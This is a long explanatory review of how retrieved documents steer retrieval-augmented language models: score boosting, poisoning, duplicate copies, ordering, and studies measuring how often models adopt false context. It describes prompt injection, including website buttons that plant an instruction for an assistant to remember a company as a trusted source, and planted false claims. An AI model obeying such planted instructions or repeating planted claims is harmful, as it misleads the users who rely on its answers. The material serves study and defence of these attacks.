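# Context manipulation in retrieval-augmented language models: how favoured sources steer answers, and how that is detected

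## How a retrieved source reaches an answer

A large language model is a program that has learned to write by training on a very large body of text. Its knowledge is limited to what it learned in training, so it can't report yesterday's news or quote a company's internal files on its own. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer using both the documents and what it learned in training. AI search services use RAG to answer questions from web pages, with citations. Many company assistants also use it, as do deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a long cited report.

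Whoever influences the documents therefore has some influence over the answers. A model's context is all the text it receives for one answer, and context manipulation means changing that text to change the answer. Someone can plant a document, copy it many times, move it up the ranking or tell the model to trust it, without changing the model. Administrators and search engineers take many of the same steps for good reasons.

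### From question to answer

The term RAG comes from Lewis and colleagues, who joined a search component to a text generator (Tang, Li and colleagues, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, 2026). The basic design has changed little. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a security paper, describes three components: a database of texts, a retriever that searches it, and the language model.

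Before any question arrives, the system splits each document into chunks, because a whole manual is too long to compare usefully with a one-line question. In one commercial product, described in OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval*, chunks are by default 800 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and each overlaps the next by 400, so most sentences of a long file end up in two chunks. Programmers also call a chunk a node. LlamaIndex's *Documents / Nodes*, part of the manual for a RAG toolkit, defines a node as a chunk of a source document that by default carries the document's metadata, such as the file name. Some systems store a knowledge graph instead of passages, and their retrievers fetch entities or relations, such as a company or the fact that a certain person runs it.

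An embedding model then turns every chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too, and the retriever compares the question's vector with those of the chunks. In the notation of Zou and colleagues, the score of a text T for a question Q is

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders that turn the question and the text into vectors (they may be one and the same), and Sim is a measure of similarity. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

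OpenAI illustrates the scoring with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65%, although it shares no words with the question. A sentence naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon scores 43%. A remark about eating a delicious moon cake shares more words with the question than either, but scores only 28%. These scores measure how closely a passage matches the question in meaning, not whether it is true, so a sentence dating the landing to July 1972 would probably score about as well as the correct one.

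The retriever sorts the chunks by score and returns the best k, called the top-k. OpenAI's search returns at most ten by default, and a developer can raise that limit to 50 or set a minimum score. A database may hold millions of chunks, but those outside the top-k have no effect on the answer.

The system then assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the retrieved chunks and the question. In an example from Zou and colleagues, the question is who runs OpenAI, the retriever finds a passage saying that Sam Altman has been chief executive since 2019, and the model answers "Sam Altman". Many systems also prompt the model to cite its sources. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model attaches a citation to each claim, and OpenAI's file search tool returns the answer with the names of the files it cites. A citation helps a reader find the passage, but it does not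 establish that the passage is right or that the model needed it. The model might have given the same answer from training alone, and that unaided answer is called its prior.

In this simple design, as Weber points out in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (2026), the language model plays no part in retrieval and only writes from what it receives. In newer, agentic RAG systems, the model issues the searches itself. Tang and colleagues see this as the main difference between an agent and a pipeline, because the model determines at run time whether to retrieve, what to look for and how often, instead of following a sequence of steps the designer fixed in advance. Each search still scores texts and returns the top k, but a text retrieved by the first search can now affect the wording of the second, so a favoured source may shape the rest of the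 evidence as well as the answer.

### Four points at which a source can gain weight

Boosting is any step that raises a source's chance of retrieval or its weight in the answer, whatever the motive. It can change the contents of the database, the retrieval score, a chunk's position and labels in the prompt, or the instructions on which source the model should consult or prefer.

The first step is choosing what goes into the database, because nothing outside it can reach the model. A hospital that loads its own treatment guidelines and leaves out the open web has boosted those guidelines about as much as possible, and most people would call that good practice. Engineers also alter documents to make them easier to find. Doc2query, an established method, generates questions that a document might answer and adds them to the document before indexing, so that real questions match it better. The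 dishonest counterpart is a planted source, a text that someone puts where a system will retrieve it in order to change the system's answers. Poisoning is the addition of planted sources to a database or to web pages from which a system retrieves. An attacker might edit Wikipedia, set up a website, or be an employee with access to the company's files.

Identical chunks get identical scores, so they rank next to one another, and a system that does not remove duplicates can fill its whole top-k with copies of one text.

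Most research on attacks concerns the stored knowledge that a system retrieves from. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 64 attack papers by where the attacker first acts. In 42 of them, the attacker starts with the stored knowledge, before any retrieval, and in five with the retrieval step. But only 4 of the survey's 56 defence papers mainly concern the integrity of the database's contents.

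Search software also lets its owner adjust the retrieval score directly. Owners most often do this to favour newer documents, since last month's version of a travel policy should usually rank above the one from 2019. Microsoft's *Add scoring profiles to boost search scores*, the documentation of a search service that developers use for RAG, covers boosts for recent documents, matching tags, nearby places and high ratings. The function that favours high ratings can also favour high profit margins, and the freshness function can promote a brand for a ten-day campaign. A shop is entitled to rank its own products this way, but a customer who asks its assistant for the best kettle gets advice with no sign that the evidence was selected partly by profit margin.

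Retrieval systems can also favour official documents. Microsoft lets administrators of SharePoint, its system for storing company documents, mark up to 100 sites as authoritative. Microsoft told customers that its Copilot assistant and search then prioritise content from those sites, which changes how existing content ranks.

Once a chunk is in the top-k, its presentation can still matter. The system has to order the chunks, and it may print a title, date or publisher above each. Some labels are meant for the reader, not the model. SharePoint labels its authoritative sites "From your organization", and Google announced in *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* that links to a user's chosen "Preferred Sources" would stand out in its AI answers. Google has found that people are twice as likely to click through to a preferred source. Whether a label also changes what the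 model writes depends on whether the system puts it in the prompt and how the model treats it there.

Finally, instructions can name a source outright. A company may tell its assistant to answer from the current handbook, and a user may ask for peer-reviewed studies only. Many assistants also have a memory, a store of notes from earlier conversations that the system adds to later ones, and Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to get themselves added to it. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for a summary of the page and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of examining links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found about 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all of them real businesses, in fields that included health and finance. These were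 attempts, and their success varied between assistants and over time as the makers added protections.

### A worked example

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a certain kettle is safe. Six chunks in the database are relevant, and the system passes the top three to the model. Now someone adds 0.10 to the score of the fifth chunk, a page written by the seller. (The example assumes that a boost simply adds to the score. Products differ, and in Microsoft's service the boost is a multiplier.)

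| Chunk | Score | Rank | Score after the boost | Rank after the boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: instruction manual | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 | 2 |
| B: buyer's guide | 0.80 | 2 | 0.80 | 3 |
| C: recall notice | 0.79 | 3 | 0.79 | 4 |
| D: forum thread | 0.77 | 4 | 0.77 | 5 |
| E: seller's page | 0.74 | 5 | 0.84 | 1 |
| F: old advertisement | 0.70 | 6 | 0.70 | 6 |

Before the boost, the model received the manual, the buyer's guide and the recall notice. Afterwards, it receives the seller's page, the manual and the buyer's guide. The seller's claim has gained weight because it was absent and is now at the top. The seller's page has also pushed out the recall notice, although nobody deleted the notice or lowered its score. Even a model that carefully compares its sources cannot take account of a notice that is not in its context, and a reader who checks every citation in the answer will find three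 genuine documents and no sign of the recall notice.

A small change is enough to push the recall notice out of the top three. Any boost above 0.05 lifts the seller's page past the notice, and the remaining 0.05 only improves the page's position among the chunks that the model already receives. A penalty of 0.03 on the recall notice would also remove it, because the forum thread, at 0.77, would then rank higher. Adding copies works without changing any scores. Two extra copies of the manual, each at 0.82, would give the manual all three top places and push out both the buyer's guide and the recall notice.

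A larger k reduces the effect but does not eliminate it. When k is four, the boost pushes out the forum thread instead of the recall notice.

Google Cloud's *Boost search results* includes a comparable case as a warning to developers. The product's boost values range from −1 to 1. In the example, two highly relevant documents from February and March 2024 rank first and second for a query made in June. The developer then adds freshness boosts of 0.6 and 0.7. A recent document of low relevance rises to first place, one of medium relevance takes second, and the two highly relevant documents fall to third and fourth. With k = 2, a model would have received neither. The developer wanted fresh results and set the boosts too high, without meaning to mislead anyone. Google advises starting at 0.1 or less and adjusting after looking at the results.

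### When an answer leans on a source

An answer depends on a source if removing the source changes the answer. To test this for the seller's page, we can delete it from the prompt and ask the same question with only the manual and the buyer's guide. If "yes, it is safe" becomes "the documents do not settle this", the first answer depended on the seller's page. If the answer is still yes, the other two chunks or the model's prior was enough to produce it, and the seller's page was not needed, even if the answer cited it.

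Removing a source to see how the answer changes is called an ablation, and researchers have built formal measures of influence on this idea. The result depends on where the source is removed. Removing the seller's page from the prompt leaves two chunks, and comparing the answers shows how much the page influenced the original. Removing it from the database lets the retriever fill the empty place, so the recall notice returns and the answer may change much more. Only the database test detects the harm the page did by crowding out the notice. Copies can defeat either test, because if the context holds three copies of a page, removing one may change nothing even though the answer rests entirely on that page.

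### Planted claims, planted instructions and honest mistakes

The seller's page might falsely state that the recall ended in March. A false statement like this, addressed to anyone who reads the page, is called a planted claim. Or the page might instruct the model to recommend this kettle whatever the other documents say. This is a planted instruction, and the attack is called prompt injection.

A planted false claim succeeds when the model does what its designers intended and reports what its sources say, whereas an injected instruction succeeds only if the model treats a sentence inside a document as an order from the people it serves. Designers can defend against injected instructions by separating the user's instructions from outside content, and Microsoft lists such a separation among its protections. This doesn't help against a false date for the end of a recall, which is not an instruction.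 Zou and colleagues regard injected instructions as the less stealthy method, because earlier studies had detected them with few misses and few false alarms. Xu and colleagues note that many defences look for abnormal text and so can miss a good planted passage, which is fluent and fits the rest of the collection.

The "Summarize with AI" buttons are prompt injection by this definition, though they plant a preference. The instruction enters once, and the assistant may then favour the company's ordinary pages for months, even when the retrieved documents contain no instructions.

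A wrong source may be an honest mistake. The buyer's guide, for example, may call the kettle safe because it was written before the recall. It is scored in the same way as a planted page, takes up one of the same three places and can produce the same wrong answer, and an ablation would show that the answer depends on it just as heavily. Because the text itself may be identical in both cases, an investigator needs outside evidence to tell an attack from a mistake, such as who added the page and when, or whether the same wording turned up in several places in one week. Correcting or deleting the page repairs the answer either way, but if someone planted it, they may have planted others.

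## A wrong document against what the model remembers

A false claim in a retrieved document does harm only if the model repeats it, and the model may have learned otherwise in training. Researchers can test which one the model follows by asking it a question without any document, asking again with a document whose answer they have altered, and comparing the replies. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, Stanford, NeurIPS 2024) did this with more than 1,200 questions and six leading models of the time.

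### Changing one fact in a real page

The questions cover six domains. Those on drug dosages come from UpToDate, a reference site for doctors, and those on news come from Associated Press stories of March 2024. Those on Olympic records, years, people's names, and places come from Wikipedia. For each page, GPT-4o wrote a question and picked out the answer and the passage that contained it.

The researchers then replaced the answer in the page with a wrong one. They multiplied dosages, sports records and figures in the news by ten different factors, from 0.1 to 10, and moved years forwards or backwards by up to a century, in steps of 20 years. They altered names and places slightly, significantly or comically. For example, Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface, and Miami became Fort Lauderdale, Marisole or Miameme.

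Each model answered every question first without a page, which gave its prior, and then with a page in a standard RAG prompt. Sometimes the page was correct, which matters because a model that ignored every page would get the top score on a test with only false ones.

### Three measures and six models

Write r(q) for a model's unaided answer to question q, and r(q|c) for its answer when the context contains document c. Wu and colleagues define three measures:

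- Accuracy = P( r(q|c) is right, given that c is right or r(q) is right )
- Prior bias = P( r(q|c) is wrong, given that c is right and r(q) is wrong )
- Context bias = P( r(q|c) is wrong, given that c is wrong and r(q) is right )

Prior bias is the rate at which a model keeps its own wrong answer when given a correct document. Context bias is the rate at which it replaces its own correct answer with the document's wrong one. The published bias figures exclude cases where the model gave neither its original answer nor the document's.

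| Model | Context bias | Prior bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% | 74.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 4.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% | 53.9% |

All six models rarely kept a wrong prior when given a correct page, but they gave up a correct prior for a wrong page between about a third and two-thirds of the time, an error called context bias. GPT-4o topped a popular ranking of chatbots in June 2024, yet only GPT-3.5 had a higher context bias, so general ability did not guarantee that a model would resist wrong pages.

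The paper also contains a second set of bias figures, half as large, in which GPT-4o's context bias is 30.4%. Dividing by all the conflicts, half of which are of the opposite kind, would produce these smaller figures. The figures in the table fit the definitions.

The accuracy column equals the average of two success rates, one for conflicts where only the prior is right and one for conflicts where only the document is right. A model would score 50% by either copying every document or ignoring every document. GPT-4o scored about 11 points higher than that, and Llama-3 did no better than 50%.

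These figures don't measure how often AI systems mislead people in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues deliberately filled the test with errors. Most pages retrieved in ordinary use are not wrong about the fact in question.

### One dosage, ten wrong values

One question asks for the maximum daily dose, in milligrams, of extended-release oxybutynin for adults with an overactive bladder. If the reference page gives 30 mg, the ten altered pages give 3, 6, 12, 24, 36, 45, 60, 90, 150 and 300 mg.

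A model is more likely to repeat a slightly altered figure, such as 36, than a heavily altered one, such as 300. Wu and colleagues found that models adopted the document's value less often as the alteration grew. The models that did better on the test had a lower rate to begin with, and their rate also fell faster. For the same degree of alteration, Claude Opus adopted the wrong value 30% less often than GPT-4o. This only partly protects patients, because a pharmacist would probably catch a tenfold error anyway, while 45 mg could easily pass for a real maximum.

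In all six domains, models took the document's value less often when they were more confident in their unaided answer. The researchers measured this confidence by averaging the probabilities the model assigned to each token of that answer. The slopes ran from −0.1 to −0.45. Suppose one model gives "30" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. By these slopes, the more confident model would adopt the altered dose 4 to 18 percentage points less often. The danger is therefore high when the page gives 36 mg and the model was unsure of 30.

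However, a model's confidence is a rough guide to what it knows. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 58% of the dosage questions correctly and assigned its answers an average probability of 0.82. On Olympic records, it answered 63% correctly, but the average probability was only 0.50. Llama-3 answered 17% of the questions about names correctly, with an average probability of 0.77.

The prompt's wording also had an effect, and the model adopted the document's wrong answer more often when told to follow the document strictly. When the prompt invited it to use its judgement, it adopted that answer less often, and its confidence in what it remembered had more influence on the choice.

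### Newer models follow a lone document even more readily

The six models are now outdated. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, ran a related test on five newer ones, using 450 questions mostly about creative works, such as who directed a given film. Each false document was a single, confidently worded sentence that replaced the correct answer with another real person or thing of the same type.

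Each model was tested with the sentence in several settings. In one, the sentence came before the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's unaided answer when the user brought in a source that disagreed. In a third, run on 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table gives the share of questions on which the model adopted the false answer. "Obscure" subjects are the third with the fewest Wikipedia page views, and "famous" subjects are the third with the most.

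| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure | After its own answer, famous | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

These rates include questions that the models could not answer unaided, so they don't measure context bias as ClashEval defines it. A fourth setting comes closer. The user's message reminded the model of its earlier answer and then presented the false sentence. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 98% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and Claude on 93%. The questions and prompts differ from ClashEval's, so comparing these figures with GPT-4o's 61% doesn't measure change over time, but the results show no sign that newer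 models are better at resisting false context.

The link with confidence remains, but it cannot be seen when a model accepts nearly everything. It reappears once the model's own answer is part of the conversation, when most models keep their answers more often for famous facts than for obscure ones. Gemini barely does this, yet when told to use its own knowledge it rejects the false sentence almost as well as Claude and GPT-5.5, so its deference looks like a default that an instruction can override.

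Jeripity Venkata also offers an explanation for why older results vary so widely. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages, and models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written around the false answer, and models adopted it about 96% of the time. When only the name is swapped, the rest of the passage can still point to the original, which gives the model a clue. ClashEval also changes a value inside an existing page, so a page written from scratch to support a false value might mislead models more often than ClashEval's figures suggest.

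The plausibility of a wrong passage still matters. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 a passage but told it to answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the cause is a dance party in the implausible passage and the planet's gravity in the plausible one.

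That drop to 33.7% is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5's 6% adoption rate under a similar instruction. The two results come from different models, and also from different materials. Sun and colleagues used whole passages with realistic evidence, and their questions had more than one defensible answer, so a model that changed its answer was not always wrong. The instruction to rely on memory seems to work well against a bare assertion but much less well against a good argument.

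Writing out a chain of thought before answering did not stop reasoning models from following a false document in a 2026 study by Jeripity Venkata. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* tested three such models, two of them also with reasoning switched off. Over the same 600 or so prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false document 284 times without reasoning and 262 times with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it 286 times without reasoning and 298 times with it. About a third of those prompts told the model to use only the document, which left less room for reasoning to make a difference.

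The models' written reasoning was also a poor predictor of their decisions. When Claude was asked about Tsutomu Seki and given a false document that called Seki a politician, it twice recalled a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet and taught guitar. It then accepted "politician" in one setting and rejected it in the other. Across all the pairs in which a model reversed its answer, the two explanations were nearly as similar as explanations for the same answer. The models' ratings of their own confidence, from 1 to 5, were more informative. On obscure subjects, models that followed the document rated their confidence 3.0 on average, and those that resisted it 4.4.

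### A wrong node in a knowledge graph

In a knowledge graph, an error can be as small as one wrong entity, or node. *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Dell'Oro's 2026 master's thesis from Milan, applied the ClashEval design to such graphs. It used 1,462 questions, each with its own graph, averaging about 1,400 entities per graph.

One question asks where Eleanor Roosevelt died, and the graph links her to Manhattan. Dell'Oro replaced Manhattan with a different name throughout the graph. The changes were slight in one version, significant in another and comical in a third, while a fourth replaced most answers with a meaningless string of eight characters. No version changed the relations, so the experiment does not show what happens when, for instance, "place of death" becomes "place of birth".

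Two retrieval methods produced usable results. In Reasoning on Graphs (RoG), a small model proposes a chain of relations, and software follows that chain through the graph. In Graph-Constrained Reasoning (GCR), the small model writes out whole paths, and a constraint limits it to paths in the graph. In both methods, GPT-4.1 or the smaller GPT-4.1-nano then answers from the paths. The table covers only questions for which the method had found a correct path.

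| Model and method | Context bias: slight | Significant | Comical | Meaningless string | Prior bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, GCR | 72% | 59% | 69% | 28% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, RoG | 57% | 46% | 50% | 8% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1, GCR | 72% | 76% | 73% | 50% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1, RoG | 53% | 49% | 51% | 16% | 11% |

The models adopted meaningless strings far less often than readable names, which fits ClashEval's finding on plausibility. Comical names are an exception, since nano adopted them more often than names changed at the significant level. This may be because comical variants keep pieces of the original. In the thesis's example, Benjamin Franklin becomes "Yi Zhou" at the significant level and "Benjamjam Franklerford" at the comical level.

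The prompt told the models to answer solely from the paths and warned that the answer might look wrong, so a model that departed from the altered graph was not following the prompt. Often it did not give the original answer either. With GCR and significant changes, nano gave the altered answer to 59% of the questions it had got right unaided, the original answer to 13%, and some other answer to 28%. The low context bias in parts of the table therefore partly reflects answers that matched neither the altered graph nor the original.

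Dell'Oro compares these results with a context bias of 31.3% for GPT-4o, but ClashEval reports that figure for Claude Opus and 60.8% for GPT-4o. Some of the graph results for readable names are above 60.8% and others are below it. The prior bias looks much higher than in ClashEval, but the evidence for this is weak. When Dell'Oro checked 100 unaided answers that had been scored as wrong, 44 were right. The figures for the full GPT-4.1 come from only 86 questions.

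### The cost of trusting documents, and of not trusting them

The simplest defence, making models stick to what they remember, would also stop them from using correct documents that they need. In ClashEval, GPT-4o answered 47% of all the questions correctly unaided and 94% with the correct page. On news questions, its accuracy rose from 9% to 97%. If a model's training data described a kettle as safe before it was recalled, the model has to follow the recall notice instead. But a model that follows retrieved pages over its training can also be misled by a false page that gives an end date for the recall.

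Much work on RAG focuses on the opposite failure, in which a model ignores a good document. Engineers call the remedy faithfulness to context. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes a method that splits the retrieved text into single statements and uses a small classifier to detect which of them contradict the model's own knowledge. It then trains the model to attend more to those statements. On one set of questions with deliberately false contexts, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 49.0% to 91.7%, and Qwen3-8B's from 64.2% to 94.3%.

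A model is marked correct on those questions when it repeats the false context. A model that had learned the true answers would need a context bias of 100% to get a perfect score. The training makes sense for a company whose handbook is right and whose model is out of date, but it also gives extra weight to planted claims that contradict what the model has learned. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) raises the same concern about steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs. The paper separately tests whether steering towards faithfulness makes a model more likely to follow misleading context.

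Ordinary training for helpfulness may have a similar effect. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (Han, Jang and colleagues, 2025) compared four open models before and after instruction-tuning, the stage that teaches a model to do what users ask. Before tuning, false text misled all four models most easily when it appeared in the assistant's turn of the conversation. After tuning, it misled three of the four most easily when it came from the user. A warning about misinformation in the system prompt helped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but made no significant difference to the open models.

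Wu and colleagues tried choosing case by case between the model's unaided answer and its answer from the document, keeping whichever had the higher probability. Answers from a document nearly always have high probabilities, so the better version ranks each answer against others of its own kind. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% and cut its context bias by about two-thirds, but its prior bias quadrupled. That trade-off was worthwhile on a test with so many false pages. In a collection where nearly every page is right, the model's greater tendency to keep its own answer could cause more errors than the method prevents.

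Models can also be trained to trust context selectively. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) pairs a correct response with the model's own misled response, and trains the model to prefer the correct one when given a misleading context, a correct context, an irrelevant context or a clean prompt. Because the question stays the same across these settings, the model can't succeed by always following the context or always ignoring it. This training can teach a model to use what it knows, but it can't provide knowledge of events after training. A model with no knowledge of the recall can't check a false end date against memory, and has to depend on whatever other documents the retriever returns.

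## Conflicting documents: repetition, order and signs of authority

A retriever usually returns several documents, and they may disagree. A search on whether caffeine improves long-term memory could return four pages in favour and five against. The model has to weigh the pages against one another, so a source has another way to change the answer if it can affect that weighing. A seller whose page can't outrank a recall notice might still influence the answer by having the page repeated, placed first or labelled as official.

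Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, studied groups of conflicting documents with a dataset called GroupQA. GPT-4o wrote its 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, which cover 95 topics. Naphade turned each question into a positive and a negative statement, searched Google for both, and kept the most relevant paragraph of each page. Two other models labelled which side each page supported, and a question stayed only if both sides had at least one page. That left 15,058 paragraphs, about nine per question, split almost evenly between yes and no. The paragraphs came without web addresses or dates, so the models being tested could judge them only by their text.

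### Three reports against five copies

Suppose three laboratories test a kettle, and each reports that it overheats. Five websites report that it does not, but all five paraphrase one report from a fourth laboratory. Assume that each laboratory is right 65% of the time, that the laboratories err independently, and that both answers seemed equally likely beforehand.

If the kettle overheats, the probability of these four results is 0.65³ × 0.35. If it does not, the probability is 0.35³ × 0.65. The first probability is about 3.4 times the second, a ratio of (0.65/0.35)², so the kettle overheats with a probability of about 78%. The number of websites doesn't affect the result, because the websites would have paraphrased the fourth report whether it was right or wrong.

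A reader who treats every page as a separate test would count five reports for the safe kettle and three against it. The ratio is again 3.4, but in the other direction, so this reader would be 78% sure of the opposite answer.

Real copies are often less pure than this. A journalist who rewrites an agency story may also phone a second expert, which adds some new evidence. If the errors of k reports are normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the reports are together worth

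k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, take this formula from earlier work by Clemen and Winkler. Five reports are worth five when ρ is 0, about 1.7 when ρ is 0.5, and one when ρ is 1. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of reports is never worth more than two independent ones.

### Repetition changes more answers than variety

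To measure the effect of repetition, Naphade took 200 GroupQA questions and gave each model up to ten documents that all contradicted its prior. The documents were either different pages or GPT-4o's paraphrases of a single page. The last two columns give the average number of documents it took to change an answer, counting only answers that changed.

| Model | Answers changed by distinct pages | Answers changed by paraphrases | Distinct pages needed | Paraphrases needed |
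|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers than distinct pages did in all four models, although the effect took longer to appear. On Llama, distinct pages worked better when there were only one or two documents, but paraphrases overtook them as the context filled up. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect in psychology, in which people rate a statement as more truthful after hearing it repeatedly.

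The comparison may somewhat understate how persuasive distinct pages are. The labelling models rated three-quarters of the GroupQA paragraphs as weak evidence, and one of the "no" paragraphs about the economic benefits of diamond mining is only a bibliography entry. Each side also has fewer than five paragraphs on average, so a typical question would run out of distinct opposing pages well before ten, while GPT-4o can always write another paraphrase. The results are good evidence that repetition persuades models, but weaker evidence that it persuades them more than an equal number of solid, independent reports would.

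When the context already contained one document from each side, repetition changed models' answers less often, and extra paraphrases soon made little difference. Only Llama-3.1-70B showed this consistently, and in some settings paraphrases still influenced the smaller models more than distinct pages did. Naphade nevertheless recommends that RAG systems deliberately retrieve dissenting documents, which they rarely do unless forced.

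*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) used claims about invented people so that models could not rely on what they already knew. Four models read news reports of each claim and judged whether it was true. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted. The reports carried the names of different invented outlets, and in the last column they also came with a note that they were all reprints of one wire story.

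| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Three copies of a report made a false claim far more believable to the two small models than one report did, and the note about the copies' shared origin made no significant difference. Gemini Flash accepted nearly everything after one report, so copies could raise its acceptance only slightly. Gemini Pro did not accept significantly more claims when it saw identical copies, but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. Different wording is poor evidence that reports are independent, now that any language model can reword an article in seconds.

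Gemini Pro also overreacted to the note. It accepted a single report 64% of the time, and three copies of a report should be about as convincing as one. But it rejected every claim that came with the note, including all the true ones.

Documents can be repeated without an attacker. In a sample of 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues found that at least 18.9% had near-copies at another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership and syndication. A RAG system that searches the news will therefore often retrieve the same report several times.

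Removing duplicates helps, but ordinary software finds them by comparing wording. In the same study, such software linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the 200 articles that phi4 rewrote. The researchers therefore added a second test, which checks how many of the names, dates and figures in a later article were missing from the earlier one. An independent report usually adds such details, while a rewrite mostly repeats those in the original. This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites but only 17% of the articles that journalists based on a common source.

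With both tests in place, the researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies. Its acceptance of false claims fell from roughly 60% to 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewrites, and 34% for rewrites with invented details. The filter also lowered its acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points.

### More text or more witnesses?

Repeating a claim across documents adds text and also makes it look as if more sources support the claim. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) separated these two effects. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and events. Each table named its source, and the two tables in a pair disagreed on one value, such as a date of birth. When each value appeared in only one table, most of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private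 individuals and social media users.

The researchers then added support for the social media version in three ways, and found that repeating the table mattered much more than naming a second user. When two different users each supplied the same table, the models' preference shifted towards social media by 34 percentage points on average, and all 13 models now favoured social media over the government. When the same user's table appeared twice, the shift was 30 points. When both users' names stood above a single table, it was only 6 points.

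Instructing the model to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by about 79% when a government source conflicted with an unattributed one, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

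Metales and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of outlets mattered. Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of the false claims when three copies came from three outlets, but none when all three came from one outlet. The same small Llama, one of the 13 models Schuster tested, preferred a table that one user had repeated. The difference may come from the task. Schuster's models had to pick one of two values, while the models in the news experiment could reject the claim. Repetition by one source may therefore be enough to sway a choice between two values, but not enough to make a model accept a claim it can reject.

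### First, last or in the middle

In 2023 Liu and colleagues found that language models answered best when the relevant information was near the beginning or end of a long context and worse when it was in the middle, an effect they called "lost in the middle". In a RAG system, a document can therefore be among the top-k retrieved and still have little effect on the answer because of its position in the prompt.

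Choosing between two documents that disagree is a different task from finding one fact in a long prompt. To test the effect of order on this choice, Naphade put one document that supported the model's prior and one that opposed it in the context, then swapped them. All the models kept their priors more often when the supporting document came first. Naphade concludes that early text acts as an anchor, but the advantage was small. For Llama-3.1-70B it was 3.5%, about half the gap between paraphrases and distinct pages.

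An earlier experiment found the opposite order effect. In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave six models one passage from a database and a contradictory one from the user, and tested both orders. A false database passage misled all six models more often when it came second, and a false user passage did the same to five of the six. These were older models, from the generation of ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and the prompts were built differently, so the two results can both be right. But together they show that models don't always favour the first document. Neither experiment used a long prompt, so neither tests the U-shaped curve.

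Because order can affect the answer, Schuster and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders before drawing conclusions about sources. A working RAG system normally gives the model the documents in one order, chosen by the retriever, and the user doesn't see how the answer would have changed with a different order. Naphade suggests shuffling the documents, which would at least stop the same source from always benefiting from its position.

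### Claims from the user and labels on documents

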